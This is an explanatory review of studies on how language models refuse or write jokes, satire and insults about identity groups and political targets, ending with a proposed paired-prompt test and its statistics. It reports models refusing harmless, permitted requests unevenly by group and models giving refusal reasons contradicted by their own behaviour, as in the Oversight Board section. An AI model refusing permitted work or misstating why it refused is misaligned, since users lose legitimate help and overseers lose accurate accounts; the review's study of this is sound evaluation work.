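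*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points out that some groups appear more often in hostile test prompts than in harmless ones, which inflates their refusal rates in ordinary statistics. Paired prompts avoid this problem by making the same requests about every group.

Changing only the group named in a request can change how hard it is to write a harmless joke. A joke about a wealthy person's spending habits can be about yachts, but one about a poor person's spending habits is hard to keep harmless. A model that is cautious only about the second request may therefore have interpreted it correctly.

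### Who may joke about whom

For *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote 80 requests with blanks for a speaker and a target. Half asked for something lighthearted or harmless, and half for a joke that mocks, attacks or belittles the target. The researchers filled the blanks with 33 identities from ten categories, always taking speaker and target from the same category. They sent the requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024 version), GPT-4o (August 2024), DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4 (July 2025). They collected 61,600 answers, including answers to requests that named no speaker.

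GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained the requested joke, so an answer that replaced a cruel joke with a kind one counted as a refusal. A human annotator checked 1,540 of these judgements and agreed with 97% of them.

The table gives the pair with the largest gaps in each category. The figures show how many percentage points more often a model refused the joke described than the same joke with speaker and target reversed. The last column shows whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's current list of traits includes the category.

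| Speaker and target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 | Who lists the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy, about poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 | Neither |
| Able-bodied, about physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 | Both |
| White, about Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 | Both |
| Straight, about gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 | Both |
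| American, about Yemeni | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 | Anthropic |
| Skinny, about fat | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 | Neither |
| Software engineer, about janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 | Neither |
| Male, about female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 | Both |
| Atheist, about Jewish | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 | Both |
| Teenager, about senior citizen | 31.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 1.3 | Neither |

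Kim and colleagues write that models refused jokes by privileged speakers "up to 67.5% more often". That figure is a difference in percentage points, and it comes from one model, Claude, and one pair of groups, wealthy and poor people. The difference is still large. Out of 80 requests in each direction, Claude refused 54 more jokes by wealthy people about poor people than the reverse. Only 40 of the 80 requests were hostile, so at least 14 of the extra refusals must have been of requests for harmless jokes.

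The refusals roughly match the comedians' advice not to punch down. On average, the four models other than Grok refused 71% of requests for an American speaker's joke about Chinese people, and 41% when the roles were reversed. They refused 73% of requests for a Christian speaker's joke about Muslims, and 60% when the roles were reversed. GPT-4o flatly refused 62.7% of requests for a white speaker's joke about a Black target. When the roles were reversed, it flatly refused only 25% of requests and offered a different joke in nearly half.

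It is less clear that the models were reacting to the speaker's privilege. The published figures for fat and skinny people let us separate the effect of the speaker from that of the target. When the request named no speaker, GPT-4o refused jokes about fat people 52.5 points more often than jokes about skinny people. When the request named a skinny speaker for the jokes about fat people and a fat speaker for the jokes about skinny people, the gap was 43.8 points. The target therefore accounted for the whole gap, and naming a speaker slightly reduced it. There are exceptions. Claude, for example, refused jokes about bisexual people 20 points more often when the speaker was straight. Overall, though, refusals seem to depend more on which group is the target than on whether the speaker is privileged.

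### Jokes about one's own group

Naming the speaker affected refusals most when the speaker belonged to the group being joked about. In those cases, GPT-4o's refusal rate was 45 percentage points lower for jokes about fat people, 35 points lower for jokes about Black people and 34 points lower for jokes about white people than when the request named no speaker. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini also became more permissive, though by less for some groups, such as teenagers. Grok 4 mostly didn't change, perhaps because it refused less to begin with.

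Kim and colleagues worry that models which give some speakers extra latitude stereotype them as weak or vulnerable. This is plausible for jokes about other groups, since the models refused on average about 15 points less when the speaker was blind or a janitor, as if such people couldn't do much harm. It doesn't explain jokes about one's own group well, because GPT-4o gave white speakers almost the same allowance as Black speakers. The model seems to have applied the ordinary rule that people may laugh at themselves.

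OpenAI's published rule, which users can't override, makes no exception for people who mock their own group. Either GPT-4o was too lenient with these speakers, or the rule needs a clause on self-mockery. The rule probably needs the clause, at least for the gentle half of the requests.

### Janitors and the poor

The ten categories in this study don't match either developer's list, since neither list includes age, body size, wealth or profession. The study includes Christians but not Catholics or any subcultures.

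Models protected unlisted groups about as strongly as listed ones. Averaged over all five models, the gap between janitors and software engineers was 25.0 points, compared with 24.8 for women and men and 16.8 for Jews and atheists. Wealth produced the largest gap for Claude and GPT-4o. Both models predate the current lists, so the results don't test whether they follow them. Still, their refusals match social rank much more closely than any list of traits.

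Whether refusing to tease a janitor is a mistake depends on the policy. A developer whose policy has a closed list of protected groups should count it as one. If the list ends with "etc.", the developer could say that the model has sensibly extended it to people who are easy to look down on. The gap between janitors and software engineers isn't evidence for either view, because neither developer has promised to treat all professions alike.

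Race is different because OpenAI's policy protects every race. If GPT-4o refused a vicious joke about Black people but wrote the same joke about white people, writing the second joke broke the policy. Kim and colleagues would also have models refuse malicious jokes, whichever group is the target, for every kind of identity they tested, while still writing harmless ones. That is a good standard for race and sexual orientation, but for professions it would make models refuse malicious jokes about lawyers, which no developer has asked for.

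### Whether the speaker meant harm

The same study also tested how models judge jokes told by someone else. For this part, the researchers replaced Grok 4 with a faster version. They gave the models 400 jokes that don't mention any identity, a quarter of them aggressive, and told them who was speaking to whom. The models had to classify the speaker's intent as benign, malicious or uncertain.

The models labeled the intent malicious 46.2% of the time when an able-bodied speaker told the jokes to a disabled listener, and 21.4% of the time when the roles were reversed. The second figure is close to the share of aggressive jokes. The rates were 51.5% when a wealthy speaker addressed a poor listener and 31.2% in the reverse case. According to the paper's headline, models labeled privileged speakers malicious up to 64.7% more often. That figure is presumably in percentage points for a particular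 model and pair, since the rise from 21.4% to 46.2% is already a relative increase of more than 100%.

The gap was wider for jokes about a group that neither the speaker nor the listener belonged to. When a white speaker told a Black listener jokes about Chinese people, the models attributed malice in 73.1% of cases, compared with 44.3% when the roles were reversed. A Chinese person who overheard the jokes would have little reason to mind them more from one speaker than from the other. The models could have answered "uncertain" but rarely did.

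These judgements matter for a policy on jokes because developers also use models as graders and filters. A grader that treats a speaker's wealth as a sign of malice will mark down answers that break no rule.

In the last part of the study, the models replied to the joke in the role of the listener. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how readily the listener accepted the joke and for how strongly the listener objected to bias in it. According to the abstract, models rated jokes by privileged speakers "up to 1.5 points higher in social harm", but some of the published averages differ by more. When speaker and listener differed in ten traits at once and had no stated relationship, the Grok model's acceptance score was 2.3 for a privileged speaker's joke and 4.4 when the roles were reversed. Grok had shown the smallest gaps in refusals, so a model can write jokes for nearly everyone and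 still predict very different reactions depending on who tells the joke to whom.

This last result is hard to call unfair, because the researchers had asked for a realistic reply, and real people do take a joke differently from a rich young man than from someone like themselves. Kim and colleagues accept that models shouldn't treat everyone identically here. Their complaint about confident guesses is stronger in the test of intentions, where models could answer "uncertain" and that answer was usually right.

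### Stereotypes about Mexicans and the French

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, left out the speaker and varied only the target. They adapted 800 hostile requests from an existing collection, mostly for texts such as essays and dialogues rather than jokes, and inserted 41 groups as targets. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. In their opening example, a model declines to produce stereotypes about Mexicans but then lists stereotypes about the French.

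| Trait | Models refused most often for | Models refused least often for |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, the French |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jews, followed by Muslims | Taoists |
| Sexual orientation | A different group in each model | Heterosexuals |

Christians and atheists were among the three least protected religious groups in every model. Women had nearly as little protection as men, which doesn't fit a simple ranking by disadvantage. GPT-4o's differences by gender weren't statistically significant, unlike in other models.

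These results are better evidence of a fault than the results on janitors. Every request was hostile, so a policy that protects all nationalities or all religions should have led to refusal every time. The "etc." in OpenAI's current published standard surely covers nationality, so under that standard GPT-4o was right to refuse requests about Mexicans but should also have refused those about the French. A developer who protects only vulnerable groups could defend treating Mexicans and Americans differently. Excluding Taoists would be harder to justify, since they have faced little persecution in the United States but a great deal in China during the Cultural Revolution.

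Khorramrouz and Levy also tested combinations of traits, which Facebook handled badly in 2017. When they combined a group that models usually protect with one that models usually don't, as in "Mexican men", the refusal rate did not differ significantly from the rate for the more protected group alone. The models behaved roughly as if one protected trait were enough to protect the whole group. But every trait in these combinations was one that policies commonly list, so the test doesn't show how models treat groups like "female drivers", which combine a listed trait with an unlisted one.

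When a model refused a request for every gender, its refusals were longest for men, even though it refused jokes about men least often.

### Why stereotypes keep coming back

A model can produce a stereotype without being asked for one. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models from the OLMo-2, Llama and Mistral families by asking them to finish 10,000 joke openings from Reddit. The openings contained no stereotypes, but the original punchlines all did.

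A classifier found stereotypes in about 55% of the jokes the model completed, and in 59% when the researchers told the model to speak like a famous comedian. These rates would surely be lower for ordinary requests, because the researchers chose the openings to leave room for a stereotype. One joke, a pun on "bar", relied on the old stereotype that the Irish drink.

Stereotyped or toxic jokes scored 10% to 21% higher for funniness. A model trained on Reddit users' votes produced those scores, so they partly measure what Reddit users like. But in a separate set of satirical headlines, stereotypes were also up to 10% more common among those that people rated as funny. The toxicity measurements are much less reliable. One classifier labeled 71% of the ordinary jokes toxic, while a language model labeled 35% of them toxic.

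If the link is real, training a model to be funnier will tend to make it produce more stereotypes. Anthropic's instruction to be wary of humour built on stereotypes would then steer Claude away from some jokes that audiences like. The instruction may still be right, but a developer who tests only whether users enjoy the jokes will be tempted to weaken it.

### Following the developer's own rules

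Unlike these studies, *SpecEval* measured models against their developers' policies. It covered 16 models, the newest from April 2025. A language model wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in a developer's rules, and the developer's own model answered them and judged whether its answers complied. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The comparison between companies is weak because each company's models were tested against different rules. Google's rules were written in 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot.

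OpenAI's rule on hateful content is one of the 46 statements in its test, so a model could score 76% overall with nearly any result on that rule. The test also doesn't pair prompts that differ only in the group they name. If a model refused every hateful request about Muslims but granted one about Christians, the test would count one failure, and the score wouldn't show that the model treated the two groups differently.

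Judging the answers is also difficult. When three people checked 60 answers, they agreed little more often than chance would predict, partly because most answers complied. The model judges could also be too literal. One prompt described an unconscious friend beside a pool and asked how to perform CPR. The judges marked the answers as violations because they gave instructions, when the rule called for a disclaimer and generic advice. A model that applies rules this literally might well fail to count Poles as protected under a list of five traits.

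### Newer models and missing refusals

The newest models in the joke studies date from 2025. Tests on some later models suggest that mentioning a group still changes their answers, although these tests didn't use jokes. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none of their equivalents in Swahili. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". The Gemini model also tested refused nothing in either language. GPT-5.2 was probably reacting to English words that its training had marked as risky. It can hardly have been applying a principle about race, since that would hold in Swahili too.

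A test of moral judgement gave a result similar to the one on speakers' intentions. According to *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026), researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stories of misconduct that differed only in details of gender. The models blamed men more and showed them less empathy. It isn't clear how much of this was harshness towards men and how much was concern for the women in the stories.

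*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that standard training for helpfulness increased such differences, partly because the groups named in the prompts affected how the scoring model rated answers. It also found that multiple-choice tests miss some failures that appear when a model writes freely, as it does when writing a joke.

Developers can also miss unequal refusals because many bias tests discard refusals before scoring, since a reply like "I can't assist with that" contains nothing to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, for example whether to offer them housing assistance. On the questions about what to do, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models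 refused none.

The researchers then gave the refusals to seven scoring tools, and none detected the disparity. Several rated a polite refusal as free of bias, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to be treated better. The refusals were also easy to miscount. Twenty of those about North Koreans used a curved apostrophe in "can't", and a search for the straight one missed them all, which reduced the ratio between the two groups from 1.76 to 1.15.

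Kashif and colleagues attribute the failure to each tool evaluating one answer at a time. The graders that developers use in training often do the same. A grader may approve a refusal to joke about Muslims and later approve a joke about Christians, and each decision can look correct on its own. To find out whether the model treats the two groups alike, the developer has to compare the answers and report the refusal rate for each group.

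## What tests show about parties, ideologies and movements

Researchers have run far fewer tests on political targets than on race, gender or religion. Most of the political tests measure something close to mockery, such as insults, persuasive writing or protest flyers, rather than mockery itself. They are still useful because the published rules do not settle whether voters and parties are protected, and a model's behaviour is often the best evidence of how its developer treats them.

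### Insults about Republicans and "leftists"

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) tested the filter OpenAI used in January 2023 to detect hateful text, rather than a chatbot. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each of 78 groups. The filter scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for hatefulness.

The same insults scored higher when they were about women than about men, about liberals than about conservatives, and about Democrats than about Republicans. Rozado concluded that the filter tended to protect groups that people on the left consider disadvantaged. He acknowledged that the party gap doesn't fit this pattern, because few people think of Democrats as disadvantaged.

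The party gap was also small. He used four labels ("Democrats", "Democrat voters", "Republicans" and "Republican voters"), and the choice of label explained only 2.4% of the variation in scores, compared with 7.8% for women and men. The rest must have come from the wording of the insults. All four party labels ranked in the bottom dozen of the 78, far below Catholics. OpenAI's definition of hate at the time named religion but not politics, which would explain why insults to Catholics scored higher than insults to Republicans, but not why insults to Democrats also did.

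A group's exact name mattered about as much as its political side. "Left-wingers" scored higher than "leftists", although the two words mean the same thing. In each of four matched pairs, the left-wing label scored higher than the right-wing one, yet "right-wing people" ranked just above "leftists". "Blacks" ranked second overall and "African Americans" 19th. People without a disability ranked above Buddhists and the elderly, presumably because the filter had learned to associate "disability" with abuse.

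OpenAI has since replaced that filter. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the Annenberg School for Communication later compared seven systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and an OpenAI moderation tool. They used 1.3 million statements about some 125 groups, according to The Independent. The systems often differed on whether the same statement was hateful, more so for some groups than others. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) have also reported ideological bias in models that moderate content. One company's filter may therefore allow an insult to Republicans that another's blocks, regardless of either company's policy on politics.

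### Funny stories that argue for a policy

The best-known test of whether chatbots treat political sides alike is Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics from US politics. The requests in each pair take opposite positions on the same issue, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on even-handedness (whether both answers in a pair were similarly helpful), how often they mentioned opposing views, and how often the model refused.

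| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers with opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The pairs include humour, but not mockery of a group. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the test, gives the sample wording "tell me a funny story arguing that…", followed by a political position. A model can write one funny story for stricter gun laws and another against them without ridiculing gun owners. The test therefore doesn't directly measure whether a model mocks Republicans as readily as Democrats.

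Humour also has little weight in the total score. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, so each type probably contributes 150 pairs. If humour is one of the nine, a model could fail every humour pair and still score 89%.

Refusals need separate attention because the grader compares how helpful the two answers are, so a model that refused both requests in a pair could pass as even-handed. Anthropic averages the refusal rate over both sides, so a rate of 5% doesn't show which side's requests the model refused.

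The comparison between companies is rough. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and found that system prompts can noticeably change the results. The choice of grader also mattered, although GPT-5 agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time when it graded a sample of the answers. They differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, whereas Claude counted this as a failure. Claude seems right, at least for humour, since a remark about complexity isn't the funny story the user asked for.

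Newer Claude models score higher. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic judged the model slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October, estimates that about 5.75% of US conversations in the Claude app touch on politics or social issues. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), the October post also reports a score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. If the set of prompts hasn't changed, that leaves only about 14 failed pairs, so the models must now pass most of the humour pairs too.

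The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own. A grader from outside Anthropic rated the two models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This is reassuring but imprecise, because 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate between about 82% and 98%.

### Limericks about kings and presidents

The study that comes closest to political mockery is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 the Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked for a limerick satirising a political leader or institution, a protest flyer criticising the same target, and three yes-or-no opinions, such as whether the leader had done a good job. It also asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified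 and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, it named four targets: a leader, that leader's office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 answers. It counted a limerick as a refusal if it contained nothing bad about its target.

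On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The table gives the rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
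| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, so the rates for satire alone must be lower than these averages. The gap appeared only in requests for criticism. Models refused 41% of requests for opinions about each group of places and nearly all requests involving violence.

If these refusals protect anyone, they protect the wrong people. A king who can imprison his critics has a weaker claim to protection from a limerick than almost any other target a user could name. The Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia, where a limerick about the Thai king is legal. The best defence of the models is that a user in Bangkok could go to prison for the same limerick, but a warning about Thai law would have protected that user without denying the poem to users in Australia.

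The results for Taiwan cast doubt on whether the models were responding to the law. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. The Claude models may have learned to be careful with anything involving China's territorial claims. The Board says it can't determine the causes, which could include training data, later training or deliberate restrictions.

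The models also gave reasons that didn't match their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer about the Turkish president, and in one refusal it wrote that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". It then wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer about Xi Jinping on the stated grounds that it didn't attack world leaders, but it also wrote every flyer about Trump and Charles. The Oversight Board cautions that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused, but users are still given these explanations, and in these cases they were false.

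The results are a limited guide for a policy on jokes. The Board used only English, switched off the cloud providers' extra filters and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, so the apps that most people use may behave differently. All of its targets were governments, institutions or the people who run them, so it didn't test jokes about any party's voters. It had the data to compare a party with its leader, such as the Chinese Communist Party with Xi, but left that analysis for later.

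### Movements without an opposite number

There is much less evidence on movements and ideologies. Rozado's labels include liberals, conservatives and leftists, and Anthropic's pairs cover positions on issues such as abortion and police reform. But no published test seems to compare how readily models joke about feminists, environmentalists, libertarians or effective altruists.

One reason may be that these collectives are hard to pair. The US has two large parties, so a tester can take a joke request about one and swap in the other. Environmentalists have no such counterpart. Pairing them with "climate change deniers" would compare a movement with everyone who holds a certain factual belief, many of whom consider that name an insult. The anti-abortion movement is a better match, since it is also a network of organisations and volunteers trying to change the law. Effective altruists have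 no obvious match, so a tester would do better to compare them with the average of several movements.

Tests that use jokes about feminists have a further problem, because "feminists" can stand in for "women". Jokes about feminist conferences are about a movement, but jokes that call feminists ugly or hysterical repeat old insults to women. A model that refuses more jokes about feminists than about environmentalists might therefore be correctly applying a rule on gender. To check, a tester would have to specify the joke's subject, such as the movement's slogans or internal quarrels.

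### A three-part test

None of these studies tests whether a model treats political targets on principle. The following test is an original proposal for doing so, and nobody has run it yet. A model passes if it meets three conditions:

- It treats collectives of the same kind alike.
- It gives the same answer when a request uses another name for the same collective.
- When it refuses, the reason it gives matches the developer's published rule.

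The first condition depends on choosing fair pairs. Suppose a tester asks for a joke about Republicans and gets one, then asks for a joke about Muslims and gets a refusal. A party and a religion differ in too many ways for this pair to show that the model is biased against Republicans. Developers' lists name religion and leave out politics, so the model may have followed its rule. Even without such a rule, different answers could be justified because political satire has value and because others assign people a religion.

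The tester may think the rule itself is wrong, but testing the model can't settle that. Comparing a party with a religion can still help check whether a model follows its developer's policy. If the policy lists religion but not politics, and the model refused more jokes about Republicans than about Catholics, it would be hard to see which rule it was following.

Two collectives can be of the same kind and still differ. One party may hold the presidency, for example, and a satirist might reasonably mock that party more harshly. But no published rule calls for a model to do this, and a model that did would have to change which party it mocked more harshly whenever the presidency changed parties.

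Rozado's results suggest that many systems would fail the second condition. A model that writes a joke about "leftists" but refuses the same joke about "left-wingers" can't be applying a principle about the people, because they are the same people. Such tests are hard to design because some new names change the target and others add contempt. "Tree-huggers", for example, refers to environmentalists but already mocks them. The table lists suggested pairs and names for the test cases.

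| Target | Another target of the same kind | Another name for it | A name that changes the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | Lutherans | Roman Catholics | The Vatican |
| The Catholic Church | The Church of England | The Roman Catholic Church | Catholics |
| Catholicism | Lutheranism | The Catholic faith | Catholics |
| Republican voters | Democratic voters | People who vote Republican | The Republican Party |
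| The Republican Party | The Democratic Party | The GOP | Republican voters |
| Socialists | Libertarians | Supporters of socialism | Socialism |
| Socialism | Libertarianism | Socialist ideology | Socialists |
| The environmental movement | The anti-abortion movement | The green movement | Greenpeace |
| Goths | Punks | People in the goth scene | Teenagers who wear black |
| Chess players | Bridge players | People who play chess | The international chess federation |

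The third condition catches a model that passes the other two by refusing everything. Such a model treats both parties alike under any name, but it can't cite a rule against jokes about parties if its developer never published one. To apply the condition, a tester reads the model's reason, looks for it in the developer's policy, and checks whether the model applied it to the other member of the pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5's claim about political figures fails the last check because the model wrote the flyers about Trump. A bare "I can't help with that", which Llama 4 Maverick often wrote in the Oversight Board's study, should also count as a failure because it contains no reason to check.

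A model could still give the right reason by luck, or learn to cite the policy without following it. The third condition therefore measures whether users get a truthful account of the rules, not what happens inside the model.

### Twelve refusals and thirty

Suppose a tester requests 100 jokes about each of two parties, and the model refuses 12 about the first and 30 about the second. The gap is 18 percentage points. Another 100 requests would give somewhat different numbers, so the tester needs to know how far the gap could move by chance. The usual measure is the standard error, which combines the uncertainty of the two refusal rates:

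- Standard error: √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.056
- Margin for a 95% interval: 1.96 × 0.056 ≈ 0.11
- Interval: 0.18 ± 0.11, or about 7 to 29 percentage points

The interval excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If the model refused jokes about both parties equally often, a gap this large would turn up only about twice in a thousand such tests. The size of the gap is much less certain. Most users might miss a 7-point difference, but a 29-point difference would be obvious to anyone who tried a few jokes.

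The calculation assumes 200 independent requests. If the tester wrote only 20 requests per party and sent each one five times, the answers to a repeated request would tend to agree, so the test would provide less information than 200 independent requests. In the worst case, where all five answers are always the same, the interval widens to about −7 to 43 points and no longer rules out equal treatment. Pairing the prompts can narrow the interval. If the tester used the same 100 requests for both parties, and the model refused the same 12 for both plus another 18 for the second party alone, the interval would be about 10 to 26 points.

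A tester who compares many pairs will find some gaps by chance. Among 20 pairs that a model treats equally, about one will produce a 95% interval that excludes zero. Publishing only that pair would be misleading.

Even a solid gap in refusal rates between parties might come from the wording of the requests. Testers should reword the requests about each party and measure how much the refusal rate changes, since Rozado found that changing a noun could matter as much as changing the side. They should also keep the description of the user the same, because Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, found that ChatGPT's likelihood of refusing changed with the user's stated politics, and even with the American football team the user supported.

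If the gap remains after these checks, it is good evidence that the model treats requests about the two parties differently, but not that anyone intended it to. In March 2026, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), ChatGPT flagged links to the Republican fundraising platform WinRed as potentially unsafe but didn't flag links to its Democratic equivalent, ActBlue. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. Users had good reason to complain whether the cause was a glitch or a biased policy, but the two need different fixes.

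The gap also doesn't show which of the two refusal rates is wrong. A developer could close it by making the model refuse 30 jokes about each party, which would satisfy the first condition but leave users worse off. A better first step would be to read the 18 extra refusals. If the refused jokes are harmless ones about fundraising emails, the model should have written them. If they call the party's voters vermin, the model was right to refuse, and the mistake was to write the same jokes about the other party.
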